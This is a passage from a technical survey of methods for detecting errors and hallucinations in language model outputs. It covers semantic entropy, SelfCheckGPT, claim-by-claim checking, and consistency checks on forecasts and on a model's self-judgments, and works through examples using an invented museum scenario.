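Nikitin and colleagues report better error detection than earlier methods across 60 combinations of models and tasks. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) later tested a heat-kernel version on five datasets, but with Falcon 7B and Llama 2 7B, ordinary semantic entropy had the higher AUROC in eight of ten cases. The finer score is therefore not reliably better, at least on short answers, where partial agreement is less common.

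Semantic density, which Qiu and Miikkulainen proposed in 2024, rates a single answer y by how much probability lies close to it in meaning:

density(y) = Σ_i w_i k(y, y_i) / Σ_i w_i.

Here w_i is the token-probability weight of sample i, and k falls from 1 to 0 as two answers move apart in meaning.

The next table applies these formulas to the museum answers, counting each pair as either a full match or no match. The rows that need token probabilities use the invented weights from above.

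| Score | Core answer | Strict entailment | Needs token probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise similarity | 0.30 | 0.10 | No |
| Share of largest cluster | 0.60 | 0.40 | No |
| Semantic entropy, counts | 0.95 | 1.33 | No |
| Semantic entropy, probabilities | 0.85 | 1.27 | Yes |
| Degree uncertainty | 0.56 | 0.72 | No |
| Eigenvalue sum | 3 | 4 | No |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.95 | 1.33 | No |
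| Semantic density of A | 0.67 | 0.44 | Yes |

Once a program has the entailment probabilities for every pair, it can calculate the entropy, network and kernel scores with almost no extra computation. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) recommends combining them for this reason. For a first system, discrete semantic entropy or the degree score is probably enough.

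### Replacing entailment or skipping the samples

Raveendran and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy needs an entailment model. Their method embeds each answer together with the question and groups the embeddings around representative answers. It chooses the number of groups by checking that they are compact and well separated, then calculates the entropy from token probabilities. It had the best or joint-best AUROC in 15 of the 20 pairings of four models with five datasets.

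Many of the margins were small. On TriviaQA, the embedding method scored 0.796 with Falcon, compared with 0.791 for ordinary semantic entropy, and 0.801 with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.784. Each figure had a standard deviation of 0.02 or 0.03. The researchers also tuned two thresholds on graded answers for every combination of model and dataset, while ordinary semantic entropy needs none. The results suggest that embeddings can replace entailment on short answers when graded answers are available for tuning, but they don't show that embeddings are better.

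Another weakness of the published procedure is that it considers only groupings with two or more clusters unless the embeddings are practically identical. Ten paraphrases of one answer would therefore still score above zero.

Sampling takes the larger share of the compute. OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much compute as a single answer. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid this by predicting the score from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To train a probe, they calculated semantic entropy from ten samples per question, labelled each question high or low, and fitted a linear classifier to the hidden state from one additional answer. The method requires access to the model's internals, but it doesn't require knowing the correct answers to the questions.

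The probes distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They worked almost as well on the hidden state just before the model began to answer, so a system could decline a question without generating anything. Some of the highest values may be misleading, because one biomedical dataset contains many yes-or-no questions, which tend to have low entropy, and a probe could score well just by recognizing them.

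Probes can also be trained directly on correctness to detect wrong answers. These did about as well as entropy probes on the kinds of questions both were trained on. On new datasets, the entropy probes scored 8 to 11 AUROC points higher for short answers and 2 to 6 points higher for sentence-length ones. Neither type matched the methods that draw ten samples, so a probe is a reasonable first filter for someone who runs their own model but can't draw ten samples for every question.

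### The consistency hypothesis

All the sampling methods assume that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements that can be tested:

- Sim-Correct: a right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
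- Sim-Separate: right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- Sim-Any: a right answer is more similar to the other samples, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Only Sim-Any is directly usable in practice, because the other two require knowing which answers are right.

The researchers used three datasets for question answering, two for summarization and three for translating questions into SQL, a database query language. For each prompt, they drew 30 samples, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They mostly measured similarity as the number of words two outputs share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. They used a one-sided t-test to compare the average similarities for right and wrong answers.

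On all eight datasets, the averages differed in the direction each statement predicts, with the largest differences for Sim-Correct. But the pattern is much less reliable for single questions. On the Natural Questions dataset, groups had to pool at least five or six questions before 60% of them passed the test for Sim-Any. Even that result may overstate the pattern's reliability, because the test treats all the pairs as independent although many share an answer.

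The mixed temperatures may also have strengthened the result. An answer sampled at a temperature of 1.5 is more likely to be garbled, which would make it both wrong and unlike the others. Xiao and colleagues found larger differences with mixed temperatures than with a fixed temperature of 0.25. For two of the SQL datasets, the pattern was weaker in a fine-tuned model, possibly because its wrong answers varied less.

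They also used each answer's average similarity to the other samples as a confidence score. The ordinary mean had an AUROC of 0.82 on CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on an SQL dataset. The geometric mean, which drops sharply if any similarity is near zero, reached 0.85, 0.80 and 0.76. They reported 0.18, 0.20 and 0.31 for eccentricity. These are so far below the 0.5 of random guessing that the score must be ranking answers backwards, probably because someone treated a distance as a confidence. Reversing it would give 0.82, 0.80 and 0.69, which matches the ordinary mean on both question-answering datasets.

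### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if its values match how often the answers are right, so that 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy:

calibration error = √(Σ_b (n_b / N) (accuracy_b − confidence_b)²),

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose that 60 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are right, while 40 have a confidence of 0.5 and 45% are right. The error is √(0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.05²) = 0.08.

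Calibration and AUROC measure different things. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* points out that if a model is right 70% of the time, a score that is always 0.7 has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged but can ruin calibration.

That paper tested a Qwen model on 1,500 factual questions, using the share of 16 samples that agreed with an answer as its confidence. The AUROC was 0.825, compared with 0.56 and 0.60 for two methods that ask the model about its own answer. The calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.78 and 0.70 for those methods. Agreement did clearly better on both measures, but its values were still typically about 25 points from the true accuracy, so an answer that 80% of samples agree on shouldn't be presented to users as 80% likely to be right.

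Semantic entropy isn't a probability, but a tester can convert it into one by sorting graded questions into entropy ranges and measuring the accuracy in each range. The tester can then use that accuracy as the confidence for new questions whose entropy falls in the same range. The conversion applies only to similar questions, so one fitted to trivia may be far off for medicine.

### Answer length and faulty graders

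Answer length can affect both the score and the grade. Long answers have low probabilities, which inflate entropy computed without clustering, and their extra details can split them into more clusters. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests, averaging the log-probabilities over tokens made a large difference on CoQA, where answer lengths vary, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are short.

Graders that count shared words tend to reject long answers. If the reference answer is "March", the correct sentence "Flooding forced the closure in March" has an F1 of only 2/7 = 0.29, below the common pass mark of 0.5. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade sentence-length answers and compared its grades with human ones.

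Random grading mistakes make a good score look worse. If right and wrong answers are equally common and the grader mislabels 10% of each, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. Mistakes related to answer length can make a score look better than it is. Suppose half of a model's answers are short, half are long, and 60% of each group are right. A score that rates every short answer above every long one is unrelated to correctness, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers, the measured AUROC rises to 0.65.

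Some of the question-answering results warrant caution because Xiao and colleagues used shared words both to compare samples and to grade them. A correct answer in unusual wording could therefore get a low similarity and a failing grade. Their results held up under different pass marks, but both measures still share this bias. The SQL results are more convincing because the researchers graded each query by running it and comparing its output with that of the reference query.

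Two checks will catch most of these problems. First, the tester can have people grade a sample of the answers, including plenty of long ones, and compare their grades with the automatic ones. Second, the tester can calculate the AUROC of answer length alone. If length predicts the grades nearly as well as the consistency score does, the tester should compare answers of similar length before concluding that the score detects errors.

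## Checking long answers claim by claim

A single distance between two page-long answers doesn't show how they differ. Suppose a model writes several histories of the museum, each containing 50 statements. Two might agree on 49 statements but give different dates for the closure. Another two might agree on 30 and each include 20 that the other omits. The second pair will look further apart on most measures, but only the first pair is sure to contain a mistake.

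It is more useful to check the answer one claim at a time:

1. Split the answer into claims, which are single statements that can be true or false by themselves.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It closed in March" becomes "The museum's east wing closed in March".
3. Compare each claim with every other sample and record whether the sample supports it, contradicts it or is silent about it.
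4. Combine the results into a score for each claim and, if necessary, one for the whole answer.

For answer C in the museum example, the other four answers give these results:

| Claim in C | Support | Contradict | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The east wing closed in March | A, B | D, E | None |
| The east wing closed because of flood damage | A, B, D | E | None |
| About 200 works were moved | None | None | A, B, D, E |

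Two of the four answers support the first claim, three support the second, and none support the third. A single score for C would hide the disagreement about the month.

### SelfCheckGPT

An early version of this check worked on sentences instead of claims. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, compared each sentence of an answer with other samples for the same prompt. They tried five ways of scoring inconsistency:

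- **BERTScore.** The program finds the most similar sentence in each sample, averages these similarities and subtracts the result from 1.
- **Questions.** One model writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence. Another answers them using the original text and then using each sample, and the score depends on how often the answers differ.
- **Word counts.** The program finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across all the texts. A name that appears only once is suspicious.
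- **Entailment.** An entailment model estimates the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, and the program averages these estimates.
- **Judge model.** A language model decides whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5.

GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and 20 further samples for each. Human annotators judged 27% of the 1,908 sentences in the main passages accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% seriously wrong.

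The first two columns below give the area under the precision–recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are target sentences, and recall is the share of target sentences that the method flagged. The last column is the correlation between a method's average score for a passage and the average human score.

| Method | Finding wrong sentences | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
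|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| Questions | 84.3 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| Word counts | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Judge model | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

Most of the sentences were wrong, so guessing scores 73.0 and the judge's 93.4 is less impressive than it looks. On a harder test, finding the seriously wrong sentences in passages that were not entirely invented, the judge scored 53.2 and guessing scored 29.7. Using 4 samples instead of 20 lowered the judge's correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76.

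One sentence can contain both true and false statements, so a single score for the whole sentence can't separate them. Later methods, such as *FactSelfCheck* (2025), therefore check individual facts.

### Silence is not contradiction

The two best versions of SelfCheckGPT differ in how they handle a claim that the other answers don't mention, and neither handles it well. None of the other four answers supports the claim about the 200 works, so the judge would return "no" four times, and the claim would get the worst possible score, the same as if all four had denied it.

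The entailment version ignores the neutral verdict and calculates

P(contradiction) / (P(entailment) + P(contradiction)).

When a sample doesn't address a claim, the probabilities of entailment and contradiction are both close to zero, and their ratio means little. For example, the score is 0.33 if the probabilities are 0.02 for entailment and 0.01 for contradiction, but 0.67 if those values are swapped.

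Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared this ratio with two simpler scores, both averaged over the samples. One is the probability of entailment. The other is 1 minus the probability of contradiction. With clear-cut verdicts, C gets these scores:

| Claim in C | Entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|
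| Closed in March | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Because of flood damage | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| About 200 works moved | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The scores differ only for the claim that the samples don't address. If the question has a single right answer, a contradiction means that at least one of the two answers is wrong. An omission may mean only that the detail wasn't needed, so it is better to report support and contradiction separately. The judge prompt in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025) makes this possible by reserving "no" for direct contradictions and using "neutral" when the other text has too little information on the subject.

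Lack of support can still be a warning sign. Bouchard and colleagues had five models write 500 biographies and 400 texts about science and geography, with ten extra samples for each. A language model graded every claim against the matching Wikipedia article. On the biographies, entailment scores separated right claims from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79, compared with 0.63 to 0.73 for non-contradiction scores.

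Part of this advantage may come from the grading. The grader also marked a claim as wrong if the article simply didn't mention it, and a minor but true detail may be missing from both the samples and the article. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) tests grading prompts that differ on this point. One counts any claim that the reference doesn't support as a hallucination, while another requires a contradiction or a verifiably false detail.

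The ranking also reversed when Bouchard and colleagues averaged the claim scores for each science or geography text. The correlation with the text's accuracy was 0.34 to 0.58 for non-contradiction and 0.09 to 0.50 for entailment, depending on the model.

### Turning claims into questions

One way to deal with silence is to ask about the missing detail. Farquhar and colleagues did this when they extended semantic entropy to paragraphs. They found that simply regenerating each sentence didn't work, because one sample might describe a person's family where another described the person's job. Their method instead works as follows:

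1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model gives three new short answers to each question.
4. The program calculates the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim.
5. It averages the entropy over the six questions. A high average suggests that the model made the claim up.

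One question to check the claim about the 200 works might be "How many works did the museum move?" If the new answers are "about 200", "around 200" and "50", two of them agree with the original claim, so three of the four items match and the entropy is 0.56 nats. If all four differed, the entropy would be 1.39 nats.

The program treats two answers as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other, because strict mutual entailment missed too many matches. It also assigns the maximum entropy if more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

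Farquhar and colleagues ran a small test of the method on 21 short biographies by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. The method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, whether or not GPT-4 was shown the new answers. Badly targeted questions were the main source of the method's errors.

Bouchard and colleagues had less success with questions. They used one question per claim and six answers, and even the best way of comparing the answers had an AUROC of only 0.62 to 0.65 on biographies and 0.56 to 0.59 on the other texts. Comparing the claims directly with the samples gave 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other texts. They attribute the poor result to very small claims. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" suggests the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter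 and singer, so different answers can all be right. A question such as "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but gives away the answer.

### Invented details that support each other

Once a model has written something false, it may invent further details to fit. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, give the example of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 70B wrote a biography that described him as an Irish architect and credited him with a firm, a tower and two awards. All 11 claims were wrong, yet three of the five samples supported the claim that he was an Irish architect, giving it a score of 0.6.

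Farquhar and colleagues include the preceding text when they ask their questions, so an early mistake can influence the new answers. Fan and colleagues leave that text out. Asked separately for Byrne's profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. It then estimated how far each answer contradicted the biography, giving 0.5 for "architect" and 1 for each "civil engineer". The claim's "faithfulness" is therefore 1 − 2.5/3 = 0.17. The estimate of 0.5 suggests that these judgements are rough, since "architect" agrees with the biography.

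The method combines faithfulness with support from the samples and lowers confidence in claims that follow an unfaithful one. However, the formula as printed gives zero uncertainty to a claim that no sample supports. This is probably a misprint, so anyone using the method should check the published code.

Fan and colleagues tested six models on 50 biographies and 50 other topics. Compared with sample support alone, the method raised the average AUROC from 0.833 to 0.864 on the biographies and from 0.723 to 0.740 on the other topics. They report that it needs about 47% more tokens than an earlier method, but that baseline includes the tokens for grading claims against Wikipedia, which a user wouldn't need to do. Without those tokens, the increase is about 81%. The gain is probably worth the extra tokens only for obscure subjects, where a false premise is more likely.

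People who run their own models can also use the model's hidden states to detect errors. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe on these states to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87, or 0.90 with small trainable additions to the model, compared with 0.71 for a long-text version of semantic entropy. The probe needs no extra samples, but it does need labelled training data. A language model with web search labelled the data, and a person agreed with its labels on 84% of a sample of 50.

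### How splitting affects the result

Splitting an answer more or less finely can change its support score even when the samples stay the same. No other museum answer supports the whole of C, so C scores 0 as a single unit. Splitting it into "closed in March because of flood damage" and "about 200 works were moved" gives scores of 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. Splitting it into three claims gives an average of 0.42.

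The difference is also large in real data. In the biographies that Bouchard and colleagues collected, the grader marked 65% to 79% of claims as correct, depending on the model, but only 35% to 53% of sentences, since one wrong detail can make a whole sentence wrong. Their claims were very small, about one for every four words, because of how their prompt split the text. Its example about the astronaut Michael Collins has separate claims that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he held that role in 1969. An average over such claims counts some facts several times.

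*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) avoids the problem by using tasks whose long output has only one correct version. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) grade whole responses because smaller units are hard to define consistently across prose, code and other outputs. Neither solution helps someone who needs to find the mistake in an ordinary report. In that case, the tester should choose one splitting prompt before comparing any scores and use it throughout.

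A claim can also lose its context. "It closed in March" might match a sentence about a different wing. "If the river floods, the wing will close in March" might lose its condition and become "The wing will close in March". For Bouchard and colleagues' study, two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers by hand. They found one claim that misstated the original, 13 that made sense only with the surrounding text, and only three missing claims. The answers were short factual texts, and contracts or arguments full of conditions would probably cause more errors. Storing the source sentence with each claim lets a reviewer check it quickly.

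### Contradictions within one answer

Comparing an answer's claims with other samples can miss a contradiction within the answer. Suppose an answer about a museum says that the east wing closed in March and later describes an exhibition there in April. Each claim may match some of the other samples, so neither looks especially suspicious.

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) uses one prompt to extract 5 to 15 claims from an answer and another to look for contradictions among them, including conflicts of timing and cause. A single prompt containing all the claims may miss some conflicts, but checking every pair separately would take 4,950 checks for an answer with 100 claims.

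*Beyond Correctness* (2026) counts two passages as contradictory only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions, can't both be true, and both remain part of the answer. This excludes any passage that the answer later corrects. In the museum example, the wing's closure in March doesn't contradict an exhibition there in April if the wing had reopened.

This check won't find many invented details, because models tend to keep a long answer consistent with what they have already written, as they did with Byrne.

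### Combining the claim scores

Averaging the claim scores is a reasonable default for rating a whole answer. Bouchard and colleagues also tried using the lowest claim score, which reduced the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. One unsupported detail is weak evidence about the rest of a text. *AGSC* (2026) groups related parts of an answer by theme and gives more weight to themes that take up more of the answer.

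An average can also hide one serious mistake among 99 correct claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) checks claims against source documents and flags the whole response if the documents clearly contradict even one. The same rule can work when claims are checked against samples, if only contradictions trigger it. Almost any detailed answer would fail if it were also flagged whenever a sample didn't mention one of its claims.

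### The cost of checking a page

A 500-word page contains about 100 claims at one claim per five words, which is roughly the rate in the science and geography texts. The table shows the estimated amount of work needed to check the page. Every method uses five extra samples except the question method, which needs none. The first and third rows use formulas from Bouchard and colleagues.

| Method | Calls to a language model | Pairs for an entailment model |
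|---|---|---|
| Compare claims with samples, using an entailment model | 6 | 500 |
| The same, using a judge for each pair | 506 | 0 |
| Pool the claims from all samples and score how well connected each one is | 16 | About 1,500 |
| Six questions per claim, three answers each | 2,001 | Up to 3,600 |

Of the six calls in the first row, five generate the samples and one splits the answer. At the speed Bouchard and colleagues report, the 500 comparisons would take about 40 seconds on one older graphics processor. Giving the judge all 100 claims at once, with one call per sample, would reduce the second row to 11 calls, but the judge might miss small differences. The question method needs fewer calls when claims are larger. Farquhar and colleagues had about one claim for every ten words, which would halve the 2,001 calls.

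The method that needs the least computation is also one of the most accurate. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, its AUROC was always within 0.01 of the best, and using more than five samples typically raised AUROC by less than 0.01. But their texts averaged only 80 to 156 words. An entailment model may perform poorly when comparing a short claim with a whole page, so for longer texts it is worth finding the most relevant passages first. The question method is best reserved for important claims that the samples don't mention. Asking about 5 of the 100 claims would add 100 calls.

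## Checking answers to related questions against each other

Most of the checks so far compare answers to the same question, so a model that always repeats the same mistake passes them. Asking different questions can expose the mistake if the answers constrain each other. Suppose a model puts the chance that a museum will reopen by the end of June at 0.6 and, in a separate conversation, puts the chance that it won't at 0.5. The right probabilities must add up to 1, but these add up to 1.1, so the two errors must total at least 0.1 and at least one forecast must be off by 0.05 or more. The check doesn't show which one, and both could be much further off.

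Because of this error, the model would lose money if it bet on its forecasts. Someone could charge it €0.60 for a ticket that pays €1 if the wing reopens, and €0.50 for a ticket that pays €1 if it doesn't. The seller would collect €1.10 and pay out exactly €1 whether or not the wing reopens. Economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds on Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a Dutch book exists exactly when no single probability distribution fits all the forecasts.

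### Finding errors without knowing the truth

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes such checks for models whose answers people can't grade, either because the model is better at the task than they are or because nobody knows the truth yet. Each check asks the model related questions and tests whether its answers fit a rule that correct answers must satisfy. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. A person only has to confirm that the rule holds. A violation proves that the model made an error, but passing any number of checks doesn't prove that the model is free of errors.

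The first system tested was Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Under the rules of chess, some pairs of positions should get the same rating.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating changed by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or mirror a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
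| Play the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | <0.01% |

The first row counts the largest difference across seven rotations and reflections, so each position had more chances to fail. Large errors were rare but could be severe. In one position from a master-level game, Black's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move the program recommended. Letting the program search eight times as many positions before answering reduced failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Searching deliberately for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling.

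Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using negated questions, paraphrases, quantities that can only move in one direction (such as a sprint world record), and Bayes' rule, which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A). GPT-4 had strong violations (scores above 0.2) on 11% of negation pairs, 12.5% of paraphrases, 16% of the one-directional quantities and 59% of the Bayes' rule questions. The Bayes' rule figure isn't comparable with the others because its score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap above 0.04 counts as strong, whereas a negation pair needs a gap above 0.2. They also asked identical questions four times and found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

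The legal tests covered bail and human rights cases. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 suspects, along with ten versions of each record that were clearly better or worse than the original. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. In the human rights cases, a smaller model usually kept its verdict when the researchers paraphrased a random fact. When they paraphrased the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" verdicts changed.

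### Pricing a violation

A gap of 0.1 matters more when the forecast is near 0 or 1 than when it is near 0.5. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. In the paper's imaginary market, prices move as the trader buys and sells, which keeps the profit finite. Moving the price of a statement from a to b earns the trader ln(b/a) if the statement turns out true and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it turns out false.

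For the museum forecasts, the trader moves the prices from 0.6 and 0.5 to p and 1 − p. The profit is

ln(p/0.6) + ln(p/0.5) if the wing reopens, and

ln((1 − p)/0.4) + ln((1 − p)/0.5) if it doesn't.

The best guaranteed profit comes from making these equal, which happens at p ≈ 0.5505 and earns 0.010 either way. For any forecasts a and b of an event and its negation, the result is

violation = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

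Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is 0.1 away from 1, but their violation is 0.057, more than five times as large. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failed check, so the museum forecasts narrowly fail.

They ran ten checks on forecasters built from eight models, mostly with 500 sets of related questions per check. The base questions came from prediction markets and news articles, and all had known outcomes. The table shows how closely the forecasters' average violations correlated with their Brier scores. A Brier score is the mean squared difference between a forecaster's forecasts and the outcomes (counted as 1 or 0), so a positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were less accurate. F is the forecast, and the last column shows whether a forecaster that always answers 50% would pass.

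| Check | Condition | Market questions | News questions | Always 50% passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And | F(P and Q) is within the limits set by F(P) and F(Q) | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | The same for F(P or Q) | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
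| And–or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | F(P) is the average of F(P given Q) and F(P given not Q), weighted by the chance of each | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |

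The two conditional checks are the most informative, perhaps partly because a forecaster can pass most of the others by keeping every answer near 50%. That fails the conditional checks, which multiply two probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 rather than 0.5.

Combining all ten checks gave correlations of 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38, so much of the link may arise because better models do better at everything. A second measure, based on how far a gap exceeds what sampling noise would produce, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. These correlations compare a small number of forecasters, so they don't show that a consistent forecast is more likely to be right than an inconsistent one from the same model. The pricing method also yields consistent replacement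 forecasts, here about 0.55 and 0.45, but using them didn't reliably improve accuracy.

### A check that current models still fail

Models now pass simple checks more easily. Most models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) did very well on checks involving mutually exclusive outcomes and outcomes that imply one another. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, therefore used a harder check that tests whether a direct answer matches one that goes through an unstated cause.

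Suppose a model is given a newspaper's report that the wing will reopen in June, along with the newspaper's record of past reports. Asked separately, the model gives a 0.7 chance that the newspaper is careful, a 0.9 chance that the report is true if the newspaper is careful, and a 0.5 chance that it is true if the newspaper is not. These answers imply that the report has a 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 chance of being true. If the model gives 0.70 when asked directly whether the report is true, its answers conflict.

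Potash measured such gaps in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Of the seven models tested, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps, 0.08 and 0.12, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest, 0.37. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate the part of the gap that changed with the wording from the part that persisted. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, but the persistent part was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM. The persistent part can exceed the average because its calculation squares the gaps, which gives large ones more weight. Averaging several answers would therefore reduce GLM's gaps more than Gemini's.

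The questions had computable right answers, so the gap between a model's direct and calculated answers could be compared with the error in its direct answer. Within each model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62, partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be near the truth. Which answer was more accurate when the gap was large varied by model. The calculated answer was usually closer to the truth for Gemini, but the direct answer had the smaller average error for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

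### Producing an answer and judging it

A question can also be about the model's own earlier answer. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, give an example from September 2023, when ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Every system that has a model review its own work depends on the model's answers matching its judgments of them.

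Asking a model whether its own answer is right is a poor test of consistency, because a model that always says yes gets a perfect score. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways. In some tasks, they asked at random for either a right or a deliberately wrong answer, then checked whether the model's later verdict matched the request. In others, the model had to choose between its answer and an alternative, shown in random order. Random guessing would score 50% on both kinds of task. GPT-4 averaged 76%, with 95% on trivia and 62% on arithmetic puzzles.

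A correct verdict can still count as inconsistent, for example when a model that was asked for a wrong answer gives the right one by accident.

Questions with several right answers need a different definition of consistency. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) expect the scores a model gives as a generator to correlate with those it gives as a validator across all candidate answers. But a model asked to name a tree may say "oak" far more often than "maple" while correctly judging that both are trees. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) allows for this by requiring only that the model can produce every answer it judges valid and no others.

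### The consistency dilemma

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found evidence against choosing between two equally knowledgeable models by how well each one's judgements match its answers. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts such as Bayes' rule and drug interactions.

The model first names the concept behind a benchmark question. It then writes something that depends on the concept and, in a separate call, judges or solves what it wrote. Of the twelve tests, two rewrite multiple-choice questions, four concern the reasoning behind an answer, and six concern examples and properties of the concept. Excluding cases where a test made no sense or the model got the original multiple-choice question wrong left 3,951 results.

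Because some tests are easier to pass by guessing than others, Mancoridis and Hitzig correct the agreement rate for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, so a score of 0 means agreement no better than guessing. The agreement rate expected by chance is 1/2 for yes-or-no judgements and 1/5 or 1/4 for the two multiple-choice tests. The table gives average scores for five of the tests.

| The model writes | It then has to | Score |
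|---|---|---|
| A question to which no listed option is right | Choose "none of the above" | 0.40 |
| A right answer with correct reasoning | Accept both | 0.66 |
| A right answer with incomplete reasoning | Recognize the gap | −0.08 |
| An unusual example of the concept | Accept it as valid | 0.89 |
| An example with at least one false attribute | Recognize the mismatch | 0.91 |

The measure is fairly repeatable. In a test of 200 cases run five times each, an average of 92.3% of a case's runs gave its most common result. Coin flips would average about 69%, since at least three of any five yes-or-no results must match.

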